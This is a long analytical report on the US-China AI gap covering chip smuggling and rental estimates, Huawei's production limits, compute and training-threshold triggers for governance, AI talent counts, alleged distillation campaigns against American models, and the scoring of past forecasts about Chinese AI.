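To estimate how many AI chips were diverted to China, Epoch AI's researchers first listed every publicly alleged case from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of this total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. The researchers then assumed that investigators uncover about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10% to 80%, and discounted for false allegations and for chips that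 never arrived. Their median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

At the market end, the study multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal had reported more than 70 dealers and the New York Times nearly 100. The study assumed that there were 38 to 150 dealers that year, that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and that about four-fifths of smuggled chips pass through dealers. This gave an estimate of 700,000. The headline figure of 660,000 combines the market-end and supply-end estimates, with more weight on the supply end.

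Other estimates mostly aren't independent confirmation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, which would be about 10% of the training compute China gained that year. Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 also started from the CNAS figure.

Trade records are better corroboration because they don't depend on journalists or prosecutors. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro servers' ratio of price to computing power, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents through one country. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of data from the chip research firm of that name, gives a higher total of more than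 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5 gigawatts would be around 1.3 million. That is close to what Epoch AI's median would reach by the end of 2026 if smuggling continued at the 2025 rate. However, the summary is second-hand, and the conversion from gigawatts to H100-equivalents is crude.

Smuggling also responds to export controls. When the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025, dealers moved more than $1 billion of banned chips in about three months, according to the Financial Times. Epoch AI thinks the change in controls partly drove the increase in smuggling from 2024 to 2025. A forecaster who assumes no legal imports should therefore raise the smuggling estimate, and one who expects large H200 sales should lower it.

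### Chips rented abroad

Before November 2026, Chinese developers could legally rent the same chips that they could not buy. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many they rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit is roughly the American cloud companies' 16 million minus the share used by American AI companies, so it assumes that Chinese customers rent all the rest, which is very unlikely. Even the lower limit is equal to a third of the stock inside China.

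ChinaTalk argues that Washington can't know how China uses this compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers, which the November rule requires of many foreign data centres. If the companies comply, the estimates should improve in 2027. The business seems to have been substantial, since AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud deals delayed or cancelled since the rule. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may now train at home and run their models overseas.

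### What China makes for itself

Huawei designs the chips, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, increasingly makes the processors. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 of 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, and each does several times as much arithmetic as a Huawei chip. Huawei's output, measured in H100-equivalents, is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's.

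The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Huawei's production for 2026 divides according to where it can get memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 345,000 |
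| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column is based on Epoch AI's finding that a 950 does about half the arithmetic of an H100. The rest of the 880,000 is assigned to the 910C. On these figures, about two-fifths of Huawei's output in 2026 depends on a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. Domestic output could therefore stall or even fall in 2027, whereas extending the trend from 2025 would predict another doubling.

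The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may also be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a source it hasn't named. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's 2026 output would be only about 14% lower. Later years would be affected more, because Epoch AI's projections assume that CXMT, the biggest Chinese memory maker, more than triples its HBM production between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

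SMIC is limited more by the quality of its processors than by their number. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that its advanced production would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. But export controls keep the best lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. SMIC's leading process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. Huawei also shrank each of the 950's two processors to about 400 square millimetres, from 665 in the 910C, probably because larger ones have more defects.

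Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. Its existing system links 384 of them, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and a version with 8,192 is due at the end of 2026. The performance of these systems depends on software, where Huawei is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it had to go back to Nvidia even though Huawei sent engineers to help. The 880,000 figure is therefore probably an overestimate of what Chinese developers can use.

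With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would make around one million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic case where China produces much more memory, Epoch AI estimates 12 to 18 million in 2030. The difference is so large that any forecast beyond 2028 depends mostly on Chinese memory production. Huawei's published plans for new chips are much less useful for forecasting.

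### Whether compute makes a good trigger

A compute trigger based on a rival's largest data centres would be more reliable than one based on its total stock of computing power, because large buildings are hard to hide and chips are fairly easy to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts. The site holds only about 4% of China's estimated stock, and the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips that nobody has located could be in ordinary server rooms.

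Tracking compute also gives governments early warning. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. At Horinger's ratio of chips to electricity, it would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. News of the plan came out more than a year before the first chips were due to run. Governments need that notice if an invitation takes months to negotiate, and benchmark scores don't provide it.

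A trigger should use a ratio, such as the rival's share of the world's AI computing power, rather than a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025. Five million H100-equivalents would have been about 23% of that stock at the end of the year, but adding Nvidia's 2026 production alone cuts the share to about 11%.

The United States partly controls this measure through its chip exports to China. Suppose members agreed to invite China once its stock of computing power reached a fifth of the American stock. The central estimate for the end of 2026 is a tenth, and three million H200s would raise it to about 19%. An American president could bring China close to the threshold by approving exports, or delay the invitation by refusing them. China could then argue that the United States was using chip controls to keep it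 out of the regime. A benchmark trigger is less vulnerable to this problem.

### Why training thresholds go stale

Some regulators have set thresholds for the compute used to train a single model. The threshold was 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and 10^26 in an American executive order of 2023, since revoked. A state could likewise invite a rival into governance once one of the rival's developers trained a model above a chosen threshold.

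Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave strong evidence against a trigger at 10^26 operations in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and says that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. The trigger would have missed several of the best models in the world, and outsiders would have had to apply it using bad estimates.

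Efficiency gains also help the follower stay below a computing threshold that the leader has exceeded. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with 4 × 10^24 operations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1, the comparable model that came first. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered the American model but not the Chinese one. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and the developers with the best information don't publish it.

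China also has enough chips to cross a training threshold such as 10^26 operations whenever it wants. At 40% efficiency, 100,000 H100s, around 5% of China's stock, would perform that many operations in about a month. The chips would have to be in one place or closely connected, and Horinger nearly meets that condition. Training compute is therefore a poor measure of the gap between the two countries.

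### How many AI workers a country can run

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Its importance is easier to see in a developer's total compute than in any one training run, because most of the compute is used outside that run. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users, and Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

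A country also needs chips to run its models once it has them. If each AI worker, meaning one copy of a model working without a break, needed one H100-equivalent, China would be able to run 1.6 million workers on half of its 3.2 million H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions, the United States could run at least 16 million. The figure of one chip per worker is invented for the example, but the tenfold ratio holds for any figure that is the same for both countries. So China could match the best American model and still do only a tenth as much with it, whether the work was searching for software flaws, running a company or improving the next model.

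The last of these could widen the lag. Epoch AI suggested in April 2026 that companies with more compute can put more copies of their best models to work on AI research. It judged the gains noticeable but small at the time, and expected them to grow. If it is right, a rival that kept a tenth of the leader's compute would fall further behind each year, and a lag measured in 2026 would understate the lag in 2028.

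H100-equivalents are only a rough guide to the number of AI workers a country can run, because running a model usually depends more on memory bandwidth, or how fast memory delivers data, than on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be 3.2% of Nvidia's, compared with about 1% measured by arithmetic. China's disadvantage is therefore somewhat smaller in AI workers than in arithmetic, though still very large.

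How much computing power and chip supply matter depends on the reason for inviting China. Under the verification test, China's compute stock is close to the right trigger for a treaty that limits large data centres. Under the harm test it is close to useless, because a developer with a few tens of thousands of chips could release a dangerous open-weight model that others would then misuse on their own chips.

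## Judge how talent and copying can close the gap

Chinese developers stay much closer to the frontier than their chips alone would allow. If a leader's computing power quadruples each year, as OpenAI's has, it doubles every six months, so a model six months behind performs like one from a company with half the leader's compute. The Chinese companies have about a tenth, so they would have to get about five times as much out of each operation as the leader does. That factor would be about four for a lag of eight months and six for a lag of four months. This is only a rough estimate of how much talent and copying have to explain, because it treats ability as a product of compute and efficiency alone, and rented foreign chips may supply part of the factor.

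In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI considers how a company with little compute could close the gap by inventing better methods, reproducing the leader's methods, or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Only invention could put it ahead, because the other two routes depend on methods or models that another company has already developed.

### Where the researchers are

Most counts of top AI researchers start from NeurIPS, a conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, treats researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top 20% of the field. It uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin and records where the researcher works. The share with first degrees from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, though the United States was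 still the most common workplace.

By 2025 China had overtaken the US in elite AI talent, according to a study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the papers NeurIPS accepted that year. Stan (2026) describes the study in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors, using career histories that researchers enter on the conference's submission platform. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the exact shares they found. The Economist analysed the same conference and found a slightly lower Chinese share, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

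| Conference year and study | Works in US | Works in China | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Paulson Institute | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| 2022, Paulson Institute | 42% | 28% | 47% |
| 2022, Carnegie China | 46.4% | 27.1% | 46% |
| 2025, Carnegie China | 34.2% | 40.6% | 57% |
| 2025, The Economist | not given | about 37% | about 50% |

The two studies of 2022 differ by four points on the American share, so a forecaster should compare years only within one series.

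China's rise comes almost entirely from keeping its own graduates. The Economist found that nearly 70% of the researchers with Chinese first degrees were still in China in 2025. Applying that rate to the 57% of researchers in Carnegie China's count who have Chinese first degrees gives 40%, which is nearly the whole share working in China, so few can have come from elsewhere. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person in China had made the opposite journey.

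The United States has meanwhile kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited the Paulson Institute's 2019 sample of 675 researchers, 100 of whom had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three had gone elsewhere. Those who moved to Chinese institutions were few, but they included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

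But Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. A change in arrivals takes years to affect the total number there, so its effect on the lag would come late. Arrivals also depend on American visa policy, which can change faster than any university system.

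The most detailed evidence on a single Chinese developer concerns DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025), Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five main papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, covers 356 researchers and seven papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Depending on the other 85, the true share could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, but even 41% would mean that China can train a large part of a leading team by itself.

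The 31 people who worked on all seven DeepSeek papers are more international than the other authors, and only ten of them belong to the China-only group. The 80 authors who have had an American affiliation are the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each.

The update also reports that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, which Johnston and Zegart treat as a failure of American retention. The figure is weak evidence of that, because anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to live in China. Sheehan and Zhuang measured retention the right way, by starting with people in the United States and checking who left, and they reached the opposite conclusion.

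### What the counts miss

Conference counts include only people who publish. The leading American companies treat their training methods as trade secrets, so a researcher who moves from a university to one of them may drop out of the data. Google was the top workplace in Carnegie China's 2022 ranking but had fallen behind Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST by 2025, perhaps because it lost researchers or let them publish less.

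The label "top" also covers a larger group than it used to. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, about four times as many. Many people in this group are students. City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with about 30% in the West.

Broader counts disagree even about which country is ahead. Stanford HAI judges that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but some of its talent figures come from Zeki, a company that ThePrint (2026) describes as tracking researchers outside China. Digital Science, a research data company, finds more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

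None of these studies measures the resources researchers have. Testing a new idea usually requires training models, so a researcher with few chips can test few ideas. The American companies can also outbid Chinese ones for researchers. Epoch AI puts pay for junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The counts are good evidence that China does not lack skilled people, but a forecaster can't convert them into months of lag.

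### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a developer collects a large set of prompts, usually in areas where its own model is weak, such as repairing software. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It can then throw out answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, on the stored answers by raising the probability that the student gives to each next word of the teacher's answer.

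In its original, strict sense, distillation trains a student model on the probabilities a teacher model gives to possible next words. If the teacher gives one word a 70% chance, another 20% and a third 10%, the student learns all three numbers, which carry more information than the single word a customer usually sees. Chinese developers who copy closed American models therefore mostly use a weaker form, training on the words alone, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use the strict one.

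The weaker form doesn't need much data. By Epoch AI's reckoning, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) to pass the reasoning skill of its R1 model to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. That is about four billion tokens. The result depended heavily on the size of the student:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition maths (AIME) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
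|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

So a developer still needs enough compute to train a fairly large student. Every student also scored below its teacher.

### The accusations and the answers

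In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

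The US government followed on 8 September with NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. They also described a grey market of "transfer stations", proxy services that pass requests to American models and hide the origin of those requests.

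Anthropic published new counts the same month. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them, but they cover different periods, so only daily rates are comparable:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
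| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

If an exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, a figure Epoch AI borrows for an earlier campaign, Alibaba collected about 1.5 trillion tokens in three months, more than 350 times what DeepSeek needed to teach the Qwen models.

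The accused companies have said little. None of the three had answered Anthropic by the time of TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February, and Alibaba did not reply to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and says the whole industry distils. In these remarks he defends the technique but does not deny that Alibaba used it on Claude. Anthropic accepts that companies can legitimately distil their own models, and objects to the false accounts.

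Large-scale copying probably took place, since the accusations are specific and the Chinese government has rejected them only in general terms. How much it contributed is much less clear. The agencies were careless about dates in their document, which makes it harder to trust on this point. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, in a campaign they date from late 2024 to mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the period is wrong.

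The counts also don't match the strength of the models. Z.ai's daily rate was about an eighth of Alibaba's, yet its GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release. Z.ai may have copied more from OpenAI, since the agencies say it took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, accepts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that benchmark scores can't show how much of the gains came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering.

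### How far copying can replace compute

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation and which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than their teachers, yet people comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

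"Several times" roughly matches the factor of four to six needed to explain the Chinese lag. This is encouraging but proves little, because both numbers are rough and Epoch AI doubts that distillation covers the whole tenfold gap. Student models tend to do worse on tasks outside the benchmarks and on recalling facts. They also can't learn everything from finished answers. Models develop reliable reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and train on their own successes, and a follower has to fund that training itself.

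Reproducing published or rumoured methods also helps a follower catch up. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. With only high-level information about its design, a small academic team built a rival within seven months that scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Several companies likewise followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months. But even a follower that knows exactly what to do still has to run the training, perhaps for three months, while the leader continues its own work. The leader can also learn from followers, which cancels out some of the benefit.

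Distillation also depends on the leader's choices. Anthropic reported in October that its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. This is close to an experiment on how much Chinese progress depends on copying. If copying supplied 80% of the follower's progress and stopped completely, the follower would move at a fifth of its old speed, and its lag would grow by nearly five months in half a year. If copying supplied 20%, the lag would grow by little more than a month, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in release dates. The test is imperfect, since distillers can turn to OpenAI and Google, and the safeguards don't stop ideas spreading through papers, rumours or staff who change employer. But if the Chinese lag hardly moves by the middle of 2027, that would be good evidence against heavy dependence on Claude.

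### Published research and open weights

Chinese developers also copy from one another, legally, because most of them release their weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that this lets China work close to the frontier despite its shortage of chips. When one company publishes a strong model, others can build on it without repeating the original training, as DeepSeek did when it trained Alibaba's Qwen models to imitate its own. Luong counts more than 100,000 models that outsiders have derived from Qwen. Each is a cheap experiment, and Alibaba learns from the useful ones for free.

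Openness has a drawback for the follower, because a leader with ten times the compute can read the same papers and download the same weights. Luong does not settle whether Chinese companies prefer openness or adopted it out of necessity. The companies also differ in how open they are. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 but released most of the others, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after seeing DeepSeek's success with R1.

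### Following and leading

If the leader pauses or tightens its release policy, only a follower that copies slows down, so a small lag can be a sign of dependence as well as of strength. Kimi K3 is the best single case for dependence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly on hacking, and that Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests. A model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few answers to such requests. The US agencies say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. But K3 came out only weeks after Fable 5, so the data can only have shaped the last stage of K3's training.

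Copying alone probably doesn't explain how good Z.ai's models are at hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. By Z.ai's own scores, the later GLM-5.3 came close at building attacks to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, and was well ahead of GPT-5.5, the model Z.ai had allegedly copied. Z.ai could still have learned something from American models, but it probably did much of the work itself.

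Chinese developers have also introduced their own methods, and Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with two important ones. Multi-head latent attention compresses the working record that a language model keeps of everything it has read so far, so the model needs less memory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) reduces the computing needed for reinforcement learning by removing the second model that developers had often trained to estimate a baseline for scoring answers. Instead, the model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that beat the group's average. If two of four answers are right, the average score is 0.5, so the right ones count as +0.5 and the wrong ones as −0.5.

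These are real inventions, so Chinese AI is not just copying. But they mostly save compute or memory, as one would expect from companies short of both. Larger changes in what models can do came from Google, which invented the Transformer design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, which built the first reasoning models. Luong notes that DeepSeek popularised two other techniques that are now standard: activating only part of a model at a time, which it did not invent, and reasoning in visible steps. DeepSeek also published its own methods, so the leaders could adopt them and run them on far more chips.

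SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's capabilities index show the American lead over China shrinking from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when R1 appeared. By November 2025 the lead had grown back to about nine points. Chinese developers caught up quickly once the idea of reasoning models had spread, and then American companies moved ahead again.

This pattern may not last. If better algorithms drive most progress, as Kaplan thinks, a country with many good researchers has an advantage. Epoch AI replies that finding such algorithms takes experiments, which need compute. But it doesn't rule out a breakthrough by a company with few chips, and it adds that a close follower can more easily jump ahead when a breakthrough comes. A forecaster should therefore treat China as unlikely to take the lead in any given year, but treat a long period of China following closely as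 only weak evidence that it can't.

A Chinese lead would probably appear as a new kind of ability that no American model had yet demonstrated. Wins on single benchmarks are poor evidence of a lead, since Moonshot and others already have some. A change in release policy would be an earlier sign. A company that thinks it is behind gains from sharing its work, but a large discovery would give it a reason for secrecy. If DeepSeek or Z.ai stopped publishing its methods and weights, outsiders would have good reason to suspect it had found something American developers lacked, though they would find this much harder to check.

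## Score the past forecasts about Chinese AI

Public forecasts of Chinese AI made between 2018 and 2021 mostly overestimated how advanced it would be, while those made in 2023 and 2024 mostly underestimated it. The most accurate forecasts came from crowds giving numerical answers to narrow questions. Many of the best-known forecasts can't be scored because they gave no date, no probability, or no way to tell whether they had come true.

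### What to score them against

Epoch AI's capabilities index is the most useful measure because it puts leading models since 2023 on one scale. Epoch AI found that every model to top the index had been American. The longest gap in the series was the 14 months between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the arrival of the first Chinese model to surpass it, in May 2024. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025.

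Epoch AI's statement covers models up to the end of 2025, but later evidence is consistent with it. Kimi K3 was still five or six months behind on the index in July 2026, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models on Artificial Analysis' index in early December. So no Chinese model appears to have led Epoch AI's index to date.

A forecaster seeking a more favorable assessment of Chinese AI could cite Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded first place several times since early 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% in March 2026, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023.

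Those two figures measure different things. The 2023 gap is a difference in benchmark scores, while the 2026 gap comes from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 there, and ByteDance's had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of ByteDance's rating, but that percentage is arbitrary because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing anyone's preferences. Under the usual rating formula, 39 points means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is close, but it mostly reflects how much people like answers to everyday questions, so Epoch AI's index is the fairer test of forecasts about capability.

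### The high forecasts of 2018 to 2021

In a 2018 book, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, expected China to match or pass the United States within five years in several kinds of applied AI, such as face recognition and online services. Lee cited China's plentiful data, aggressive entrepreneurs and government support. In March 2021, the US National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress, warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within ten years if trends did not change.

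Neither forecast can be scored. Lee's deadline passed in 2023, when the most capable general models were all American, but Lee was writing about products and markets and gave no measure of who was ahead in each. Someone could fairly say that Lee was right about face recognition and missed the technology that came to matter most. The commission's warning runs until 2031 and applies only if trends don't change. The United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, so if China never takes the lead, the commission's defenders can say that the trends changed.

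*What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian 2019), a Fortune article, reported that by 2019 the conventional view rated China's AI strength highly. The article is mostly about Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, who thought that strength was exaggerated. Ding pointed out that researchers outside China cited American papers and patents more often than Chinese ones, so China's large totals might hide lower quality. He also noted that counts of China's AI workforce could include people with only technical certificates, and that China's database of a billion faces was less exceptional when compared with the FBI's 640 million.

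Ding was right about the next few years, though this forecast also had no date or probability. Ding's method held up better than the conclusion. Ding asked whether each impressive number measured anything that would make models better, and most did not.

### The low forecasts of 2023 and 2024

After ChatGPT's release, opinion swung the other way. In June 2023 Foreign Affairs published an essay by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding that called China's AI prowess an illusion and argued that regulating American AI would not give China the lead. The essay was accurate about the state of Chinese AI that month, since no Chinese model passed GPT-4 for another 11 months. It is hard to use as a forecast, though, because readers could take "illusion" to mean that China would stay far behind, a claim its argument did not need.

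Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had chaired the National Security Commission, gave a more specific estimate in May 2024, putting the American lead at two or three years. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 that month, 14 months after GPT-4's release, so his estimate was already at least ten months too long. By the end of 2024 Schmidt was saying publicly that China had caught up surprisingly fast. Such an early, open correction is rare in the record and deserves some credit.

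The most carefully argued low forecast is Nathan Barnard's *China-AI forecasts*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2024. Barnard thought it "very unlikely" that China would mount a meaningful challenge to companies in America and its allies in the race for transformative AI without major political reforms. The argument starts from economic growth. Chinese income per head was about the world average. In the last 70 years only South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong had gone from poor to rich without oil, and of 53 rich countries and territories (leaving out oil states and microstates) only two were not democracies. Barnard thought that poor rule of law would keep China from becoming rich, and that a country stuck at middle income would struggle to compete at the frontier of AI.

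The last step in Barnard's argument is the weakest. A commenter replied that eight coastal provinces and cities, with 480 million people and an average income of about $18,000, produce nearly all of China's high technology. Those areas could support a few excellent AI companies whatever happened to the national average. The forecast is also too vague to score, because Barnard didn't say what would count as a meaningful challenge. Most people would probably call a rival that has stayed four to eight months behind a meaningful challenge, but Barnard was writing about transformative AI, which could still be years off.

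Another forum post, from early 2023, did attach probabilities to its claims. It gave 60% to the claim that China was overhyped as an AI superpower, and 70% to the claim that the United States was "much more likely" to build transformative AI first. The second claim can't be checked because it is itself about likelihood. After a reader complained that a third claim, at 65%, was three claims in one, the writer split it. The post gave 90% to China still mattering in second place, 90% to second place meaning a delay of perhaps only a year or two, and 80% to that gap growing as the technology matured, which multiply to about 65%. The 80% claim can at least be compared with events, and so far the gap has shrunk, from 14 months in 2024 to between four and eight months.

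The same post listed in advance what would change its forecast, a practice more forecasters should copy. The list included Chinese developers closely following the West, and advanced AI being possible with less computing power or weaker chips than expected. By 2026 the first had plainly happened and the second had partly happened, so readers could tell that the forecast needed revising by the post's own criteria.

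### Working the Brier score

The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily because it squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.

One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster. Someone who gives ten events a 10% chance each, and sees one happen, scores 0.81 on that event and 0.01 on each of the others, for an average of 0.09. That is much better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%, and no other single probability would have scored better on those ten events. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts, and there are few about China.

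Most of the usable past forecasts about Chinese AI come from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. Its question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* stood at 83%, with the middle half of forecasts between 72% and 90%. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) posted it on 30 May 2023, and it resolved as yes a year later. Wildeford (2023) had posted a broader question a few weeks before theirs, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* It resolved as yes in September 2023, eight months before the question about China, so another non-democracy evidently had a frontier lab first.

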